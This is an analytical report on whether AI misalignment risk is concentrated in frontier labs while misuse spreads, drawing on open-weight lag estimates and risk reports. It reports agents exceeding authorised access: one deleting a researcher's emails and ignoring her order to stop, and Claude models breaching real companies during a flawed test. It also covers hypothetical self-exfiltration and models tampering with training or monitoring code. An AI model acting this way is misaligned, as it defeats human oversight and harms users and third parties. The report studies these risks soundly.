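# Misalignment and misuse: how concentrated each risk is among AI developers

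## What misuse and misalignment are, and what it means for a risk to be concentrated

Misuse and misalignment are two ways an AI system can cause serious harm. In misuse, a person or organisation deliberately uses the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system pursues goals or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. Both have become practical concerns as companies build general-purpose systems that write software, search the internet and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

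Many people who work on AI policy think catastrophic misalignment is mainly a risk from frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability existing at the time. They think misuse can come from anyone who can get a slightly older model, or one that its developer has published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the subject in roughly this way. It discusses misuse in connection with published models, which spread across borders and which nobody can recall, and loss of control in connection with the automation of work inside AI developers. If this view is right, a law that binds only a handful of companies would address most of the risk of catastrophic misalignment but only delay misuse.

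### The terms

In 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described an espionage campaign that is a plain case of misuse, because the people involved wanted the intrusions. According to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but members of a Chinese group chose the targets.

The same article includes a small, clear case of misalignment. Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent (a model connected to tools so it can act as well as answer) to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. The agent deleted hundreds of messages and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. She had to rush to her computer to shut it down.

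She managed it, so this was not loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and treats such cases as hypothetical. In an invented example, a system copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach, works there towards a goal nobody gave it, and defeats each attempt to shut it down. The report names three conditions for loss of control. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and somebody must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Other definitions are looser. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of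 Control* (2025), covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases by severity and persistence. Only cases that are both severe and lasting bear on catastrophe.

Open-weight and closed models differ in who has access to their weights. Weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. The developer of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer or its authorised hosts, and everyone else uses the model through a service. The company running the service can refuse a request or close an account. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, open-weight models "come with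 no undo button", so a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control permanently.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts dangers by intent rather than by the kind of damage because the remedies differ. A developer restricts access and watches for abuse to stop a malicious user. A misaligned system calls for better training and oversight, and after that the kind of precautions a firm takes against an untrustworthy insider. The paper's definition of misuse covers only users who act against the developer's wishes, while the wider definition above also includes a developer or government that uses its own model for harmful ends.

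### Three cases that strain the distinction

Real incidents are messier than the definitions. Take an agent that receives a harmful order and then goes beyond it. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an attacker who sent instructions to an agent running on DeepSeek and left it to work. When its attempts on one software product failed, the agent rated that product a poor target, weighed up other known flaws and moved to a different product. No human had asked for the switch, as Il Foglio points out. (None of the agent's autonomous attacks got in.)

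This is still misuse, because the attacker wanted to break into exposed systems and the agent only chose among means to that end. A useful test is whether the user would have objected. The attacker would have objected to one event in the episode, when the agent misconfigured a file server and so exposed the whole operation to security researchers. Shah and colleagues would call that a mistake, their term for harm that a system causes without realising it. If the agent had kept attacking after the attacker called it off, the case would have been both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues allow for such mixtures, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights.

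An agent that somebody builds to cause havoc is a case of misuse even if nobody steers it, because its design matches what its builder wanted. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an agent designed to perform up to 100,000 malicious actions with no human approving any of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The researchers used a decoy that did not run the attacker's tools, so the instructions are evidence of what the agent was designed to do, not of any damage.

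Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues observe that a person might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. If the builder of a far more capable agent later wants it to stop and it does not, its actions from then on are ones that neither its developer nor its user intends. This matters for concentration because the person who starts such a chain of events need not work at a frontier developer and needs only a capable enough model without working safeguards.

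The hardest case is an agent that breaks into a real company during a badly configured test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations in this way (Kumari, *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*). The models had been told to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The prompt said they had no internet access, but an error had left the machines online. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the prompt set no limits on where they might look. In one incident the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model attacked the real one.

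Nobody wanted this, so it was not misuse. Whether it was misalignment depends on the definition. In Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, Anthropic maintains that the models did what they were asked to do in the test, mostly under a false belief about where they were, and that it found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and by that definition most of the runs were mistakes. But two of the four runs against the company with the shared name are much harder to call innocent. In those runs, Kumari writes, the model acknowledged that the target appeared genuine and went on, reasoning that it must still be part of the exercise.

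All three incidents count as misalignment under the wider definition, which depends only on what the developer and the user intended. An advantage of this definition is that nobody has to determine what a model knew. But it groups confused systems with systems that work against their developers, and most fears of catastrophe concern the second kind. A count of misalignment incidents alone is therefore poor evidence of how likely loss of control is.

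### Concentrated in what sense?

A concentrated risk may be one that few people create, one that few people can set off, or one that few people can prevent. A risk can easily be concentrated in one of these senses but not in the others.

If a company publishes the weights of a model good enough to guide a novice through an attack on a water utility, that one company has created the danger, but anyone with suitable hardware can use the model for an attack. Before publication, the company could have prevented this danger by keeping the weights to itself. Afterwards, prevention falls to utilities, software suppliers and the police, who had no say in the decision to publish. The risk still has a single source, but the ability to cause harm and the work of preventing it are now spread across many people and organizations.

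Misalignment is about as concentrated as a risk can be in internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, often before release. The same company trained the model, decided what to connect it to, and can switch it off if anyone can. Bengio and colleagues stress that the danger depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. When a developer sells access to a model, customers often decide these things. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* discusses an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website when it was supposed to be researching public health spending. The article treats both the developers and the deployers of such agents as potentially liable. Misalignment that arises in a few laboratories can thus do damage through thousands of customers, though the developer can still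 do much to prevent it as long as the model is closed.

For a legislator, the ability to prevent harm matters most, because a legal duty works only if the person it falls on can carry it out. Knowing where a danger originates helps identify that person but is not enough on its own.

### The claim as an argument

Set out in steps, the case for treating the two risks differently runs as follows.

1. Catastrophic misalignment requires the most capable systems in existence.
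2. Only a few developers have those systems.
3. Catastrophic misuse requires only a fixed level of capability.
4. Fixed levels of capability spread.

Therefore frontier-only regulation, which applies only to developers above a high threshold of computing power, spending or revenue, covers most misalignment risk but covers misuse risk only for a time. How long it covers misuse depends on the lag, the time between the leaders reaching a capability and another group reaching it.

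Much of the reasoning comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). In their model of falling training costs, the biggest spenders on computing power reach new capabilities first and others reach them later. They conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". Their work supports premises 2 and 4. It gives less support to the contrast between the two risks, because they list "evading human control" among the dangerous capabilities that will spread, and they expect the spread to make both accidents and misuse more likely.

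The difficulty is that premise 1 can mean two things. A danger may begin at a fixed threshold, a level of capability that is dangerous whatever other systems exist, or at a moving threshold, a level that is dangerous only relative to the best systems available to defenders. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) places his civilisational concerns at what he calls powerful AI. He describes this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, with enough hardware to run millions of copies. Only the richest developers could assemble that at first, but the threshold is fixed, so premise 4 applies to it. If such a system is enough for loss of control, trailing developers (those whose best models match what the leaders had months or years earlier) will eventually build one too, and frontier-only regulation will then cover misalignment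 only for a time as well.

So the contrast holds in full only if the threshold for misalignment rises as models improve, making last year's model no great threat to a world defended by this year's, while the threshold for misuse stays fixed. Neither assumption is obviously true. Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders with better models could find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones, which would raise the threshold for some cyber misuse too. They also suggest that biotechnology may favour the attacker even when defenders have superior models.

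The sections "Misalignment risk inside the leading laboratories" and "Misalignment risk outside the leading laboratories" cover the evidence on premise 1. "Why dangerous capabilities spread, and how far behind the leaders others are" covers premises 2 and 4. "Misuse by individuals and small groups" and "Misuse by those who control the strongest models" cover premise 3, and "What rules for frontier developers alone reach and miss" discusses the conclusion.

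### Few actors with a large chance, many with a small one

Even if every premise is true, whether the spread-out risk is larger or smaller than the concentrated one still depends on how many actors there are and how likely each is to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose that *n* actors could each cause a catastrophe in a given year, each with probability *p*, and that what one does has no bearing on the others. The chance that a particular actor does not cause one is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them does is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

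1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In an invented example, five laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a misalignment catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 per cent. If 10,000 operators have access to an open-weight model that some of them might misuse, the group reaches the same 4.9 per cent when each operator has a chance of about 5 in a million. That is about 2,000 times smaller than a laboratory's chance, because there are 2,000 times as many operators. Nobody could measure such a small probability for an individual, and a modest error in it or in the number of operators would change which group looked more dangerous.

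The operators' figure should also include only the risk the model adds, since some operators could do harm anyway with older models or a search engine. This addition is called marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the increase beyond the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

The independence assumption fails most clearly. If all five laboratories rely on the same flawed training method, they may fail together. If they always did, the chance of any catastrophe in a year would drop from 4.9 per cent to 1 per cent, but all five catastrophes would happen at once. Operators are linked too, since publishing one set of weights can give all 10,000 a new ability at the same time, and one software fix can remove it. Competition also makes one laboratory's caution depend on how fast others move. Shah and colleagues have a separate category, structural risks,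 for harms that arise from the interaction of many parties and that no change in one person or one system would have prevented. The formula cannot include these harms because there is no single actor to assign the *p* to.

The two groups also affect each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment need not do so in principle. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. Work that lowers the laboratories' 1 per cent could therefore raise the operators' 5 in a million.

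The formula also gives every catastrophe the same weight, whatever its size. If a laboratory's failure would be permanent and worldwide while an operator's attack would devastate a single city, the laboratory's failure is the greater risk even when the two are equally likely. If it were a hundred times worse, the 10,000 operators would together have to cause about five disasters a year to match the five laboratories in expected harm, rather than the one every twenty years in the earlier comparison.

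The operators also differ from one another. If 9,995 of them have no wish to hurt anyone and the other five each have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9 per cent, the same as for the laboratories. So even when thousands of people are able to cause harm, the risk may come from only the few who would. A regulator can list the five laboratories but cannot know beforehand who the five operators are.

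## Why dangerous capabilities spread, and how far behind the leaders others are

The 10,000 operators in the example above can misuse a model only if they have access to one that is capable enough. They get access either when the cost of training such a model falls until many developers can afford it, or when somebody who has already trained one publishes the weights. Falling costs can take years to put a capability within reach of a small developer, while publication has recently taken months.

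### Falling costs help the leaders too

Pilz and colleagues describe training as the conversion of money into performance, in two stages. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing power. The price performance of hardware, *f_h*, determines how many calculations that money buys, and the efficiency of the developer's algorithms, *f_a*, determines how good a model those calculations produce. Performance *p* is therefore

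*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something the model can do with that performance, such as write working code. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the two because performance tends to rise smoothly, while a capability may appear abruptly.

Both functions improve with time. Between 2006 and 2021 the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022 the computation needed to recognise images at a given accuracy halved every nine months because algorithms improved. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a model to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

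This progress has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so every developer improves, including the richest. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied them to data. A better method makes *d* training examples worth as much as some larger number *g*(*d*) used to be, so a developer with little data can do what once took a lot, and a developer with a lot can do better than anyone could before. Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to money instead of data.

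Their illustration has three actors: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a second company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a capability X. As efficiency improves, the big spender gets there first, then the second company, and eventually the individual. By then the big spender is well past X, because the same efficiency gains that brought X within the individual's reach also let the big spender train more capable models. The leaders therefore tend to encounter new dangers first, and those dangers later spread to everyone else.

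The first developer to build a model with a dangerous capability may not notice it. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer without rigorous tests may release a model before discovering everything it can do. Malicious users may then discover the missed capabilities at the same time as everyone else.

The simple version of the model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from better methods, and that they use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Two changes have lengthened the leaders' lead: their spending has grown fastest, and they have become more secretive. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4.

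The third assumption matters more for misuse, because people can use models they could never have trained. They can pay for access through a service or download published weights, such as those Meta released for Llama 2 in 2023. They might also steal a leading developer's weights, and Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A successful thief would have almost no lag. But a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, so theft might add one dangerous actor rather than the thousands that publication adds.

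Performance ceilings also reduce the leaders' advantage. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer brings a useful improvement, and anyone can match the best. If a model's usefulness for some harmful task has a similar ceiling, trailing developers will fully catch up with the leaders on that task. Some dangers may also first come from developers who spend far less. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues note that similar specialised tools could help somebody design a biological weapon. A rule that identifies dangerous developers by their spending would miss such a tool.

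### Fixed and moving thresholds

The access effect spreads a danger only if the danger begins at a fixed level of performance. Let *L*(*t*) be the performance of the leaders' best model at time *t*, and suppose a follower reaches each level after a lag of *k*, so its performance is *L*(*t* − *k*). If a danger begins at a fixed level, the follower becomes dangerous exactly *k* after the leaders do, however much the leaders improve in the meantime.

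With a moving threshold, an attacker succeeds only if its model is close enough to the defenders' best model. Call the largest gap at which it can still succeed *m*. If the defenders have the leaders' models, the follower is dangerous only while

*L*(*t*) − *L*(*t* − *k*) < *m*

The left-hand side is the gap in performance between leader and follower. As long as this gap stays larger than *m*, the follower never becomes dangerous, however good its models get in absolute terms.

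Share trading is a clear example of the moving kind. Pilz and colleagues use it to illustrate competition in which only relative performance matters, because a trader with slightly faster software can profit from a small market inefficiency before anyone else does. So last year's best trading program may earn nothing this year. Designing a toxin is closer to the fixed kind. A toxin remains poisonous when better models appear, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for an agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design.

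Misuse risk is usually thought to spread to many developers while misalignment risk stays concentrated among the leaders. This contrast holds only if the capability threshold for dangerous misuse is fixed and the threshold for dangerous misalignment rises over time. If both thresholds are fixed, both risks spread. If both rise, strong defenders could contain last year's models whether a criminal is directing them or they are acting on their own. If only the misuse threshold rises, misalignment risk spreads more widely than misuse risk. Even a precise measurement of how far other developers lag behind the leaders therefore cannot establish the contrast by itself.

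The inequality also shows how a danger with a moving threshold could still spread. The gap closes if the leaders slow down or reach a limit, or if the lag shrinks. It also closes if the leaders keep their best models to themselves, because the defenders are then working with something weaker than *L*(*t*).

Attacks on software are one of several serious dangers that fit neither type cleanly. Defenders with better models may find flaws first, but that helps only where somebody installs the repair. For a water utility that runs ten-year-old software, the threshold is fixed. A repair can even help the attacker. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update (study summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).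 The fixes were already public, so the model did not have to find the flaws itself. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop. A weaker model can evidently be dangerous until people receive the update, even if a stronger model found the flaw first.

Loss of control is a mixed case too, for a different reason. When a developer uses a model internally, its own staff have to defend against it with whatever monitoring tools they have. A trailing developer whose model matches last year's frontier may also have last year's monitoring, or worse, and better models at other companies don't help it. The leaders' models could help later, if the system escaped and other organisations had to find it and shut it down. So the threshold may be nearly fixed inside each company but move outside it.

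Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies could run more copies of a model, and run them faster, which might let them defend others even after followers had matched the quality of their models. Running more copies also helps an attacker, because a thousand copies can search for weaknesses in a thousand places, while somebody with the same weights and one server can run only a few. A threshold defined purely by capability doesn't account for this difference in danger.

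### How long a small developer would have to wait

Take a capability with a fixed threshold that costs $500 million to train today, and a developer with $5 million to spend. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100. If it falls by a factor of *r* every year, the wait in years is

log 100 ÷ log *r*

If costs fall threefold each year, the wait is about 4.2 years. It drops to about 2.6 years if they fall sixfold, 1.7 if sixteenfold, and 1.1 if sixtyfold. A developer with $50 million would wait half as long at each rate, because it needs the cost to fall only tenfold. A growing budget also shortens the wait. If costs fall threefold a year and the developer doubles its budget every year, the wait is the same as if costs fell sixfold a year and its budget stayed fixed.

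Historical figures support the slow end of this range. In the ImageNet example, costs fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The trends in chips and image-recognition algorithms together give a factor of about 3.6. For language models, Pilz and colleagues cite the company Mosaic's claim that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price two years later, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year. But these figures all stop in 2022, two of them concern image recognition, and the third is a company's claim about its own product. The rates of 6, 16 and 60 are assumptions, chosen to show how much the wait depends on the rate, which is hard to measure.

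The annual rate is hard to measure partly because developers differ so much in efficiency at any given time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2025 the American company xAI released Grok 4, which scored 147.4, and the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap almost entirely, yet Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computation to train. Epoch labels its computation figure for Grok 4 speculative, and Alibaba may have tuned its model to the tests or learned from other companies' models. Even so, the estimated gap between these two models, released in the same month, is as large as the whole hundredfold reduction in the example. An annual rate estimated from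 a few pairs of models can therefore vary enormously depending on which pairs are chosen.

How fast costs fall also depends on whether they are the costs of reaching a level of performance for the first time or of repeating it. Getting there first involves failed experiments and untried methods. Repeating it a year later is easier, since the follower knows that it is possible and may know roughly how. The cost of repeating is the relevant one for the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it probably falls faster.

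Once any developer publishes the weights of a model with the capability, the actor with $5 million who only wants to use the model does not need to train one. The wait falls from between one and four years to the lag between the leaders and the best open-weight developer, plus the time it takes to find hardware.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted the days back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score, and it counted a model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

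That test is lenient. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. The gap in scores also suggests that four months is a low estimate. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which the company released eight and a half months apart.

More recent estimates from general tests are similar. METR, a research organisation, scores models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, fitted trends to METR's data and concluded that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the figure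 agrees closely with Epoch's.

The lowest estimates of the lag come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, and run to December 2026. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his method. For each model with published weights, Raschka counts the days from when a closed model first reached the same score to when the developer published the weights. He uses one early version of a benchmark index because later versions changed the tests. Most lags fall between two and six months. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) was 95, and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

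These numbers are low partly because Raschka measures the lag on the day a model comes out, when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a day each day until the next good open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Epoch averages over every day in its period, so its figure includes this growth.

A general score may be a poor guide to any particular danger. The best evidence on a dangerous capability concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

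AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, and that older model was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. The headline range of four to seven months therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on longer attacks.

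An American evaluation was less favourable to V4-Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US government's standards institute, tested the model in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models overall. By comparison, it was five months behind on short cyber tasks and more than seven on a long one. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

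Government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest models in the skills that matter for attacks, although its release on 16 July 2026 had briefly suggested that the lag had almost vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in a test of building the visible parts of websites. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest models achieved the most serious result, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, for 20 of the flaws on average, while K3 achieved it for none.

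K3 did better on the simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Even one success matters to a defender, because an attacker with the weights can try again. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. However, the simulation was easier than most real networks, since nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

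Other cyber estimates are close to AISI's. Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind on a set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The length of attack that the best models can carry out has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model 5.7 months behind can carry out attacks about half as long. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index.

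Across these results, the best open-weight models are two to eight months behind, with most estimates between four and seven. It is much less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch's general figure rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Epoch's October figure for cyber is also at the top of AISI's July range.

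AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests. None of these lags covers help with biological weapons or the ability to evade human control. Premise 1 depends on the latter, and a lag of several months there is a guess based on how models perform at other things.

### What a lag leaves out

All of these comparisons measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available for testing. Its developer may have been using it internally before then, and may have better models that it has not released, as METR's findings in "Misalignment risk inside the leading laboratories" suggest. Epoch AI lists this as one reason why its estimate may be too low. Open models may therefore be further behind the frontier than they look, which is reassuring about misuse. But the most capable systems may also be running where no outside tester has seen them, which makes misalignment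 more worrying.

Scores on public tests may also exaggerate what open models can do, because a developer that trains with a well-known benchmark in mind can raise a model's score without improving its real work as much. Epoch notes evidence that open models do worse on private tests, whose questions nobody can train on. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. It cautions that private tests may understate what some open models can do. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through other companies' services, and a badly configured service can make a model look worse than it is. If the paper's correction is right and applies to Epoch's estimate of four months, the lag would be closer to eight months, which is what CAISI found for V4.

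Someone who has a model's weights may also be unable to run them. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. Another widely used program for running models requires at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The lag is therefore longer for a person working at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

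Renting hardware gets around this, and it is cheap. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But the hosting company can watch its customers, so a criminal who rents gives up some of the privacy that open weights offer. The section "Misuse by individuals and small groups" covers how easily people remove the safeguards built into the model itself.

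A lag in months also doesn't measure how much capabilities improve in that time. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind the closed frontier. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If progress speeds up, the lag can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same or grows. If the threshold is fixed, only the months matter, because they are all the time anyone has to prepare, but the gap in capability is what protects defenders when the threshold moves.

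An average lag also doesn't predict when a particular ability will spread. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI stresses that its results do not show whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps, on the same schedule or at all. Defenders who plan around a seven-month lag may have more time than that, or less if the leading developer takes a while to recognise what its model can do.

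### The dispute over how Moonshot built Kimi K3

How long the lag lasts depends partly on how followers catch up. They may do their own research, or they may use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a leader's model to copy some of its capability. A company can distill a closed model without access to its weights by asking it a great many questions and keeping the answers.

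In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its Claude models on a large scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The argument became a diplomatic dispute after Moonshot released K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model in developing K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). American officials also raised the possibility of sanctions.

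China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The ministry said that the accusation lacked "any actual evidence" and that Chinese companies owed their progress to years of basic research. It cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and said that some Chinese models already led the world in some respects. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET remarks that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries.

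The point about timing has some force, because Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in the middle of July, which left little time to build a very large model out of Fable's answers. Those answers could more plausibly have made a smaller contribution. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous quantity of text, then post-train it to shape how it reasons and responds, and they could add distilled answers fairly late, during post-training. In his commentary, thezvi calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks its post-training is closer to the frontier than its pre-training, which is consistent with this. But he is judging the finished model from outside the company, so his assessment cannot establish what Moonshot did.

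How much control the leaders have over the lag depends on how much followers rely on distillation. If followers rely on it heavily, a frontier developer can slow them down by detecting fraudulent accounts or by releasing its best models to fewer customers. Followers would also find it hard to overtake the leaders by copying them, so some lag would persist. If followers rely mostly on their own research, guarding the outputs of closed models will achieve little, and the lag will depend more on talent and access to chips. Governments try to limit access to chips through the export controls discussed in "Policies for capabilities that are already widely available". Distillation also weakens the assumption that a large training budget keeps others from acquiring a capability, because the money a leader spends on a model it sells to the public may make the same capability cheaper for others to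 reproduce.

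## Misalignment risk inside the leading laboratories

Outsiders can distill a model only if they can query it, so they cannot distill one that its developer has finished but not released. The case that misalignment risk is concentrated starts with these unreleased models. The strongest models exist first inside the companies that trained them, where they run in large numbers with privileged access and help build their successors. People outside those companies can see very little of this activity.

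### What happens to a model before release

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted Risk Report, its own assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models, covering the period to 15 July. On that date the company's most capable model was Model 2, which was unavailable to customers. Anthropic judged it slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5 model. The company has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

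Internal use combines capability and opportunity, two of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control, earlier than any other use does. If some level of capability is enough to undermine human control, a model inside a developer will probably reach it first, before customers, academics or most government testers can study how the model behaves. Model 2 may never get that wider scrutiny.

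In an earlier risk report, Anthropic described the danger as a model using its powerful access within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. At an AI developer, those systems can include the code used to train the next model, the tests used to judge whether it is safe, and the software used to monitor the agents themselves. A fault that can lead an agent to delete messages in a customer's inbox could, in a developer's training code, cause damage that nobody notices until a later model is in use. Models already have the opportunity to cause such damage, since Anthropic's staff use its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and Claude writes a "large majority" of the company's production code (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the Risk Report on this).

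Rare faults occur regularly when a developer runs many copies of a model. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every million tasks. A customer who gives it 100 tasks a day would see the fault about once every 27 years, while a developer whose agents complete a million tasks a day would see it about once a day, provided someone was checking for it. Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does, but that is an offhand figure.

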